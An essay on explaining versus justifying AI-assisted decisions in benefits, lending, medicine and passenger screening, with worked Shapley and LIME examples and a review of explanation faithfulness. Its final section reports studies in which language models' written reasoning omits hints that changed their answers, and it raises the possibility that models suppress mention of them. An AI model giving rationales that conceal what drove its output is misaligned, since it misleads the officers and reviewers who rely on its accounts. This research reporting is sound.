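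A more serious objection comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes the bioethicist Alex John London, who concluded in 2019 that insisting on explainable systems can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma similarly hold that a doctor may trust a system of well-established reliability even if nobody can explain its outputs. On this view, a patient should want the treatment that works better, even if no one knows why it does.

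Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and benign dictator, but that won't persuade anyone who cares only about results. His better reply is that medicine meets conditions that are often missing elsewhere. Researchers can test a medical tool in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. But if a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts that he will be rearrested if released, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

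The aspirin example also weakens Lazar's argument less than it seems to. A doctor in 1950 couldn't explain how aspirin relieved pain, but she could explain why she had prescribed it, by describing the patient's symptoms and the drug's record. Lazar mostly asks for this second kind of explanation. A hospital that uses an opaque diagnostic system could meet much of his demand by saying who approved the system, what it was tested on, and how the doctor used it in a given case.

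Buijsman challenges the medical argument even on the assumption that only results matter. In high-stakes settings the AI system rarely decides alone, so we can't judge the accuracy of the final decisions from the system's accuracy. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate tool than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort with the more accurate tool. Errors are also harder to correct if nobody knows the reasoning behind them.

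This shows that an accurate system isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that deciders need explanations, because Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement. He responds that participants in those studies were no better at predicting the system's outputs, so the methods had not really explained anything. This reply risks making the claim untestable, since any explanation that fails can be dismissed as not an explanation. He does cite a few experiments in which explanations designed to make the task easier to check reduced over-reliance. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better final decisions, his argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

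He proposes changing the system's role so that the decider can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. One system for suspected sepsis suggests possibilities and further tests, and the doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. A health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the others to employees, who judge them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee why.

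Buijsman thinks such arrangements also satisfy Lazar and Vredenburgh. That seems right for Vredenburgh, but only partly right for Lazar. The employee can explain the rejection, but not why the system held the claim back while paying a similar one at once. If the system sent one group's claims to the slow queue more often, a record of each rejection would not show it.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

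People often don't know why they made a decision, and make up reasons afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates this objection to demanding more transparency from AI as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that if it is, the demand is mistaken.

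Hill disputes the second premise. He says that people's hidden mental processes are fairly uniform and familiar to us from long experience, while those of AI systems vary with their data, design and goals and change quickly. Discrimination is one of his examples. Zerilli and colleagues say that bias isn't unique to machines, and they compare compulsory software maintenance to the continuing education required of professionals. Hill answers that AI may create new forms of racism and new ways to hide them, and that our experience with biased people won't help us find either.

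Fifty benefit officers in a single office may read the same file differently, whereas a fixed scoring model will give it the same score each time. But if the model scores gaps in medical records wrongly, the error affects every claimant with such a gap. Scale is therefore a better reason than inconsistency for requiring more explanation from software than from officers. Officers also have a claim to privacy about their thoughts, which software doesn't.

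Lazar's reply doesn't depend on AI being worse than people. An institution can state the procedure it followed, the evidence it used, the rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike, and who had the authority to decide, all without examining anyone's private motives. It can do the same when software is involved, and the same standard applies in both cases. This seems the strongest answer to the objection, although it means that an officer who refuses claims on a hunch and records nothing also fails the standard.

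The objection does weaken the argument that institutions owe explanations because the public demands them. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, the strength of these objections is weak evidence of what institutions owe. Lazar derives the duty to explain from power, so that argument doesn't depend on public objections.

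### A benefit refusal, a loan and a diagnosis

In reply to the objection that many AI systems don't govern anyone, Lazar applies his standards only where people use a system to govern. He thinks a great deal of private power counts as governing. For example, governments have left much of online copyright enforcement to platforms, which remove too much material because they can be held liable for removing too little. He doubts that users' acceptance of a platform's terms makes its power legitimate, since people can't reasonably opt out of digital life and the data one user shares reveals things about others.

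Refusing a state benefit is the clearest case, because the agency governs, the stakes are high, and the claimant can't apply to a rival agency. In the invented claim, Lazar's argument entitles the public to learn who set the refusal threshold at 60, on what authority, and why a gap in medical records raises a score. Vredenburgh's right entitles the claimant to the rule, the reasons for it, and someone who can help her understand them. Buijsman's argument concerns the officer, who is more likely to suspect that a clinic failed to send its files if he knows that the gap raised the score. Lazar's argument alone might allow the agency to send parliament a full report on its system and the claimant a one-line letter.

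Lazar's argument is harder to apply to a private lender. A bank that refuses a loan is deciding how to use its own money, and few people think its lending policy needs a democratic vote. Its licence and the general law may give it all the authority it needs. The bank also has less power over applicants who can try another bank. But if most banks bought their scores from one company, that company's position would begin to resemble Northpointe's, and Lazar's argument would apply more strongly to the company than to any of the banks.

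Vredenburgh's argument fits the lender better because it doesn't require the bank to govern. It depends on whether people can do without credit. Where incomes are very unequal, poorer people may need a loan to get an education. She would require more personal explanations there than in a country that made banks use a variety of scoring models. US law already requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for adverse credit decisions.

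The publicity argument is weakest for a doctor advising a patient. The doctor recommends a treatment, the patient accepts or refuses it, and both want the same result. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier draft of his paper, Lazar listed trust as one of two exceptions to the need for explanation. The patient still needs reasons to choose, but that need comes from her autonomy and would exist even if the doctor had no public role.

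This changes when the hospital uses a score to decide who gets the last intensive care bed or who waits longest for surgery. Patients' interests then conflict, because giving a bed to one patient denies it to another, and the hospital is setting the rules for distributing a scarce service. A public hospital owes an account of the rule, and of who approved it, to any patient whom the score moves down the list and to the citizens who fund the hospital.

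## Explaining how a decision was made and justifying it

An explanation of a decision describes how it was made, including which inputs the system used, what score they produced, and what the officer did with the score. A justification shows that the decision is acceptable under the governing rules. A reviewer checks an explanation against what happened, so an explanation that everyone finds reasonable can still be false. To check a justification, the reviewer compares it with a rule and the facts of the case, so it can be sound even if nobody had it in mind when deciding.

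Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer base their account of legitimacy on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. According to Tajouri and colleagues, they treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to a person. It is descriptive and draws only on the system itself. A justification is normative and needs an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm. They then make justifiability and contestability the key requirements for legitimacy, which makes sense because people can't tell from knowledge of a system alone whether its outputs are acceptable. If an institution claims that they are, somebody must be able to dispute the claim.

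Algocate is an interactive framework that uses norms to argue for and against a decision. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this kind of justification with a lender that refuses a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%. The lender cites its credit policy and the consumer credit law behind it. The applicant objects that she has just found a permanent job. The lender answers that the rule exists to prevent over-indebtedness and that it must hold every applicant to the same limit. They now disagree about whether the rule should apply to her, so a chart of the model's inputs would not help either side.

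*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* accepts building on norms but finds the framework difficult to implement, because it needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. A program can compare a debt ratio with 45%, but it can't apply a rule that medical evidence must be "adequate" until someone has turned "adequate" into a formula. If a gap in the records counts against a claimant and a consultant's letter counts in her favour, the program also needs a rule for which outweighs the other. The parties often disagree about exactly that, and the ranking would settle it before anyone had heard the case.

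The paper's alternative is to hold deciders to their own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so if an applicant can show that she would have repaid, the bank can't dismiss her argument without giving up its own aim. This is more practical, but it deliberately excludes challenges to the principles themselves. The objection is a strong one against automating Henin and Le Métayer's framework, but it only slightly weakens their claim about legitimacy, since tribunals apply vague standards without first translating them into logic.

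Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer on a more basic point, denying that a justification must refer to an external norm and connecting it instead to the search for the recipient's agreement. Their study of French university admissions shows that a system can comply with a norm without winning that agreement. The designers of Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, consider it fully compliant with the law. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute that, but they believe that a good student deserves the course of his or her choice, so legal compliance doesn't persuade them. It seems better to say that the designers have offered a justification under one norm and failed to persuade people who hold another. Otherwise any applicant could invalidate the justification by refusing to be persuaded, which was also the problem with the effectiveness condition.

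### Four combinations

A lender refuses an applicant whose debts take up 52% of her income. The system compared the ratio with the 45% limit, and an employee confirmed the figures. The refusal is both explained and justified, since the letter gives the ratio, the limit and the law behind it.

An explanation can also be accurate while the decision is unacceptable. Suppose a system that screens air passengers flags a man, and a feature attribution correctly shows that his religion raised his score more than anything else. EU law on passenger data forbids criteria based on religion, so a more accurate attribution method would only make the breach clearer. Tajouri and colleagues give a real example that involves no discrimination. Parcoursup's predecessor often had to use a lottery to choose between candidates of equal merit for crowded courses. A lottery is easy to explain, but in December 2017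 France's highest administrative court stressed that this one had no legal basis.

The third combination is a justified decision with a false explanation. In a variant of the invented benefit claim, the law bars anyone who earns above a certain amount, and the claimant earns more. The refusal letter cites the rule and her earnings, both correctly. But the model recommended refusal because of the gap in her medical records, the officer accepted the recommendation, and a colleague then searched the file for a defensible ground. The rule justifies the refusal, but the letter gives a false account of how it was decided. The next claimant with a similar gap may have no earnings, and the agency will have learned nothing from this case about how its model treats gaps.

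A decision can come with neither an explanation nor a justification. Suppose a French university rejects a strong student with a standard letter about limited places. The letter would be equally true of every rejected candidate, so she learns neither how the department ranked her nor which criterion put others ahead. Tajouri and colleagues report that rejected candidates very often get standardised replies, partly because the people running a programme may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period. The department may well have had a good reason, which would make the rejection justifiable, but nobody has yet justified it.

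Institutions often seem to leave out how the rule applies to the facts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict a user's content to give the ground for the restriction and explain why the content falls under it. Brandes examined one real statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text giving that explanation, or 24 under a stricter reading. The sample is small, and the counts are rough because a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its work.

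### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

Some philosophers would see little wrong with the benefit letter. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. An explanation needs motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. Their example is a fully transparent and otherwise fair formula for allocating donated organs that gives anyone who drives a red sports car a lower chance. Understanding this formula would make patients trust it less.

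Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly prefer algorithmic justifiability to openness about an algorithm's inner workings. By justifiability they mean the algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, and they think this serves fairness, trust and contestability better.

Babic and colleagues support their view with the example of American appeal courts. An appeal judge asks only whether there were legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge's true motives were. But a trial judge gives those reasons as part of deciding the case, and the appeal judge assesses the decision by them. In the benefit letter, a colleague supplied the reason after the decision.

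The law on public agencies is less tolerant of this. Brandes cites a 2020 ruling in which the US Supreme Court allowed an agency to elaborate on the reason it had given but not to add new ones, partly so that people who sue don't have to keep responding to new reasons. Without such a rule, if a claimant proved that her earnings figure was wrong, the agency could then cite the gap in her records instead. EU law requires institutions to disclose the reasoning they actually followed, and treats a failure to do so as a procedural defect. Under that approach, the benefit refusal could be defective even if it was lawful in substance.

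Substituted reasons can also hide discrimination. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers to hire locally to support the local economy. Many people would accept that reason, but it may hide the use of addresses to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants.

Babic and colleagues are right that motives don't affect whether an outcome is acceptable. If a patient should get the organ, she should get it whatever calculation put her first. But many rules also restrict the grounds on which officials may decide, and nobody can show that a decision complies with such a rule without knowing what the grounds were.

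### Justifying a model and justifying a decision

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "justification" for two tasks. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* uses the word for the question of whether an institution can defend using a model at all, across everyone the model might assess. In this sense, justification concerns the model's record and the rules for its use, while individual cases fall under contestability.

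The paper divides this kind of justification into two types. The first, epistemic justification, concerns whether the model is reliable. Developers test the model on data it wasn't trained on and infer that it will perform about as well in use if the new cases resemble the test cases. This inference works equally well for an opaque model. Most people can't do this testing themselves, so experts produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards.

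Moral justification concerns matters such as fairness, the right to decide, and people's well-being. Reliability is close to a precondition, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat some people unfairly. But reliability isn't enough. Babic and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts from health records whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Even if the prediction is excellent, the hospital still has to decide whether telling the patient would respect their dignity and autonomy. If a hospital allocates scarce organs by algorithm, the main question is whether the resulting distribution is fair.

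The choice of what to predict can undermine both kinds at once. In a well-known example, developers have used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A model may predict costs accurately and still misidentify who needs care, so good test results on costs don't show that it identifies need correctly.

Suppose a benefit model gives the right recommendation in 970 of 1,000 tested claims, and the agency has the authority to use it and has checked it for unfair patterns. The agency can defend using the model, but it has not yet justified refusing a claimant whose clinic failed to send her files, because her claim may be one that the model gets wrong. The test result gives the officer a reason to take the score seriously, but only the rules on entitlement, applied to her circumstances, can justify the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations* notes the opposing view of the philosopher Dishaw,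 that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. That seems right for shared decisions, because an officer is deciding about one person. Conversely, if the claimant does earn too much, the refusal is sound, but this is not evidence that the agency should use the model.

### The passenger-data judgment

The clearest legal treatment of these questions concerns air travel. Under an EU directive, airlines pass booking data to a national passenger information unit, which looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases and "pre-determined criteria". If it finds a match, a member of staff must review the case before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Human rights groups objected that this was mass surveillance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European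 Union upheld the directive but read it narrowly, noting that such automated processing has a "fairly substantial" margin of error.

The Court required the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, so that they pick out people whom officials might reasonably suspect. Units may look at how people prepare for and make their journeys. Units must include exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones, and review the criteria regularly to reduce the number of innocent people flagged. They may never base criteria on a person's race or ethnicity, politics, faith or other convictions, union membership, health or sexuality. Even a neutrally worded criterion is prohibited if in practice it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

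The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If such a system changes a rule after officials have approved it, they can't justify a match by pointing to the rule they approved.

The Court's second reason was that AI technology is opaque, so it may be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. The staff review might then become pointless, because the reviewer wouldn't know what to confirm or reject. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to challenge the match as discriminatory. Statistics could show that the program flags one religious group too often, but not whether it flagged a particular passenger because of his religion. If a rule bans certain grounds, as this one does, officials need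 a true explanation of a decision before they can justify it.

The Court allowed the authorities to keep the criteria secret during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

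Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Rotenberg (2022) reads it as prohibiting machine-learning techniques. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, calls the passage on self-learning systems ambiguous and interprets it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. The wording favours the narrower reading of the prohibition, since a model that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval doesn't change itself. But the argument from opacity applies equally to a frozen neural network. An agency that relied on the narrow wording would still have to explain how its reviewers and the courts could do their work.

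### When the person supplies the justification

One reply is that a system needn't justify anything because the person who decides can do it. Ferreira and Monteiro report that physicians reading chest X-rays with AI support are often looking for justification more than explanation. They want information from outside the image, such as the patient's history or how common a diagnosis is, and often have a specific question that reflects a hypothesis they already hold. If the system's finding fits the hypothesis and the other examinations, they can defend the treatment on medical grounds without describing the model.

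A justification is good when the decider's reasoning could have led to a different decision. Suppose one doctor suspects pneumonia because of a fever and the sound of the patient's chest, and then the system marks the same lung. Another doctor has no opinion until the system reports pneumonia, and then writes that the patient's cough is consistent with it. If the system had reported a clear lung, she might have written that the cough was consistent with a cold. Her reason is true, but it supports either answer, so it only rationalises the system's output. The two doctors' notes might still look almost the same in the patient's file.

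A reason found after a system makes its recommendation can still help explain the decision. A doctor may notice a shadow only because the system marked it, then examine it, order a further test and become convinced that the recommended treatment is right. A negative test would have changed her mind, so her reason both justifies the treatment and helps explain how she reached her decision.

Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who warns that public bodies may offer justifications after the fact. She notes that the law may need a way for a named decision-maker to show that he didn't simply adopt an automated output. The passenger-data judgment gives some idea of how. Units must set objective criteria for the staff who review matches and document each review, and the authorities must prefer the human reviewer's result where it differs from the software's. A benefit agency could adopt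 the same rules. It would be harder for an officer to pass off the model's answer as her own if she had to record what she checked besides the score and what finding would have led her to pay the claim.

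## Whether the explanation is true of the system

An officer can account for her own part of a decision by writing down what she checked and what would have changed her mind. To account for the score, she relies on an explanation that software produced, which is faithful only if it correctly describes what influenced the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness slightly more narrowly, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Most tests use this narrower definition, since they compare the explanation with what the model does when its input changes.

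Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person reading it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that led to the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that a language model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully describe the reasoning that led to it.

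An implausible explanation can be useful. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it sorted 94% of new messages correctly. Their explanation method showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This is not a sensible way to recognise atheism, and a method designed to produce explanations that readers find plausible would have hidden it.

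A complete explanation mentions everything that contributed to the output. If both inputs raised the benefit claimant's score, a letter that mentions only the gap in her records is true but incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case in question.

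### How LIME and Shapley attribution work

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It has five steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random parts.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
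4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum to the scores, using only a few of the parts. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how far g's outputs are from those of f, the model being explained. π gives more weight to altered copies of the input that are closer to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity.

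The fitted sum, known as a local surrogate, can fail in two ways. First, if the real model is strongly non-linear even near this case, no simple sum will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which a benefit agency could easily do in its case files. Second, the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain, so two runs on the same claim can give different weights.

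Shapley attribution borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as players and the score as the result. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S ranges over every group of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the method fills them in from the files of a reference population and averages the results. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to the average score when it joins S.

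Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score has three properties: the shares and the starting value add up to the score, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also show that LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one of these properties, but that weighting the copies differently makes it produce Shapley values.

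### One claim with two main reasons

In the invented benefit claim, the model scored the claimant 80 based on a gap in her medical records (A) and her recent part-time earnings (B). Suppose the agency can compare her either with everyone who claimed last year or only with the people it paid.

| | Compared with all claimants | Compared with paid claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with neither input known | 30 | 20 |
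| With only the gap known | 50 | 30 |
| With only the earnings known | 40 | 60 |
| With both known | 80 | 80 |
| Share of the gap (A) | 30 | 15 |
| Share of the earnings (B) | 20 | 45 |

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, and each input's share is the average of what it adds in each. In the first column, the gap adds 20 if it comes first (from 30 to 50) and 40 if it comes second (from 40 to 80), so its share is 30. The earnings add 10 if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their share is 20. The two shares sum to 50, the difference between 30 and 80. In the second column, the gap adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, and the earnings add 40 or 50. The shares are 15 and 45, which sum to 60, the difference between 20 and 80.

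Both calculations are correct, and they explain the same score, given by the same model to the same claimant. But a letter based on the first column would give the gap as the main reason, and one based on the second would give the earnings. This can happen if many of the people the agency paid also had gaps in their records but few had earnings, so her earnings distinguish her from them more than her gap does.

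Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't settle which column to use, because it applies only once somebody has decided what a missing input means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that many Shapley values exist despite the proof, and that the chosen population changes the attributions significantly. It also matters whether the claimant's unknown earnings are drawn from the whole population or only from people with similar gaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, which gaps in medical records and earnings probably aren't.

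The choice of comparison group can even reverse the sign of an input's share. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a model computes x₁ − x₂² for someone whose x₂ is 4. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the share of x₂ is −3, and if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12. Increasing x₂ lowers the score in both cases, so a person who took the +12 as advice to increase x₂ would lower her own score.

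The table also shows a problem with naming a single main reason. If the agency replaced the gap with records typical of the reference population, the average score would be 40 in the first column and 60 in the second. If it replaced the earnings instead, the averages would be 50 and 30. The system recommends refusal only above 60, so on these averages either change alone would have prevented the recommendation. A claimant whose clinic failed to send her files needs to know about the gap even if the agency correctly calculates that it is the lesser reason.

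### What the agency has to disclose

The US rule that lenders must give principal reasons for a refusal leaves them some choice in how to identify those reasons. Under the regulator's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the interpretation gives two example methods, which compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different principal reasons and both comply.

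Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices that tell applicants why a lender refused them. The method uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the inputs. The bank's researchers illustrate it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice has to show the applicant where she fell short of approval. Their argument is convincing, and such a reference would work for a benefit letter too.

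Joint effects are harder to attribute. In another of their examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

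Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither any weight.

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should therefore report its assumptions too. An explanation framework that uses attributions should disclose at least the reference population, how the method fills in unknown inputs, and the rule for choosing which reasons to mention. The claimant doesn't need all of this. A phrase such as "compared with people whose claims we paid" would show her whom she is being compared with, and the letter should also name any input whose correction alone would have changed the recommendation. The reviewer needs enough detail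 to repeat the calculation.

The agency should also make these choices before it sees the case. Otherwise an officer could try one population after another until the letter gave the reason hardest to dispute. The arithmetic would be correct in every version, but the agency would have chosen its reason after the decision, much like the colleague who searched the claimant's file for a defensible ground.

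An interpretable model avoids much of this. In the formula in Tajouri and colleagues, for example, each recent default adds 0.5 to the applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee show that for such a formula, with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. An applicant with two defaults gets a share of +0.5 if the average is one, and −0.5 if the average is three, as though the defaults had helped her. But she doesn't need the share, because she can see in the formula that each default counts 0.5 against her. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

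### When methods and tests disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusing a loan, and another in which it pushed the model towards approving one. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

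Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Sarpong and Commey think "which explanation is correct?" is usually the wrong question, since the methods measure different things. That is true of the two columns in the benefit claim, but it shouldn't excuse every disagreement. If the same method gives different answers when run twice on the same file with the same settings, the difference is noise, and an institution shouldn't send the explanation to anyone.

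Researchers have proposed many tests for choosing between explanations by checking them against the model. The deletion test, or comprehensiveness, removes the inputs that the explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls. The retention test, or sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. A third test, infidelity, makes random changes to the case and checks whether the explanation's attributions predict each change in the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

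In a variant of the benefit claim, the deletion and retention tests rank two explanations in opposite order. Suppose the score starts at 30, earnings add 20, and a gap in the claimant's records, a missed appointment, or both add a single penalty of 30. A claimant with earnings, a gap and a missed appointment scores 80. The first explanation consists of the gap, and the second consists of the earnings. Deleting the gap changes nothing, because the missed appointment still triggers the penalty, while deleting the earnings lowers the score by 20, so the second explanation does better on the deletion test. Keeping only the gap gives a score of 60, which is closer to the original 80 than the 50 from keeping only the earnings, so the first explanation does better on the retention test.

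Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single but incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but does not specify what people may take the explanation to mean, which they think should depend on the explanation's purpose. The deletion test seems to suit the claimant because it finds corrections that would help her, but a version that deleted one input at a time would miss the effect of correcting two related errors together. Her record may contain such errors, since the clinic that failed to send her files may also have failed to record that she attended her appointment.

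The tests also have practical weaknesses. Deleting an input can produce a case unlike any in the model's training data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of earnings, so the score may fall partly because the case is unusual. Shanklin and colleagues quote earlier researchers who judged some of these measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tests can still be useful, because they give a definite result once someone has decided what to compare and why, but this criticism is a good reason to distrust a single figure labelled "faithfulness" in a supplier's brochure.

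People can also exploit the freedom to choose. Sarpong and Commey report that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction. A reviewer therefore can't accept an attribution as evidence just because it looks sensible and the organisation under review supplied it.

### Rationales written by language models

Language models can write the rationale for a recommendation and increasingly make the recommendation too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that these rationales can help summarise a pattern or suggest a hypothesis, but argues that a plausible rationale doesn't identify the source of a decision.

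*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes Turpin and colleagues (2023) as the foundational demonstration of this in modern language models. When they added material favouring a particular answer to the questions, such as a supposed expert's opinion, the models shifted towards that answer, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the added material. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

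Developers have since trained reasoning models to produce long chains of written steps before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested three of them and found that they described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models did, though still not very reliably. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

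*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures and repeats the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 questions, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Acknowledgment was least common, at 35.5%, for hints that relied on the models' tendency to be consistent, and was 53.9% for hints that invited them to agree with the user. How the developer had trained a model mattered more than the model's size.

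Benefit files contain real versions of the hints that researchers plant in experiments. For example, a previous officer may have written "probably fraud" in the margin. If the note influences the model but the rationale mentions only the gap in the records, the next officer will believe she has two independent reasons for suspicion when she has one. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young cites, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so an officer may never hear about the influences she would consider harmless.

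Young also used keyword counts to find that the models acknowledged the hint in their hidden reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, the gap matters to the decider, because office software is likely to show her only the final answer. An agency that wanted to keep the more informative text would have to store the full reasoning with the case.

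These percentages depend on what the researcher counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The lowest rate came from the classifier that required the reasoning to present the hint as a real reason for the answer. For one model, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the range suggests. Still, even the classifier with the highest rate found many cases in which the reasoning didn't mention what had changed the answer.

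*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the method more directly, claiming that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that counting mentions can mislead in the other direction, since a model may mention the hint in a final check when the hint had no influence. The first claim is plausible when the written steps produced the answer and the hint only biased them. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without being mentioned. But an officer reading steps biased by a note in the margin can't tell that they were biased. For a public decision, an account that omits the note isn't good enough, even if it accurately reports every step that followed.

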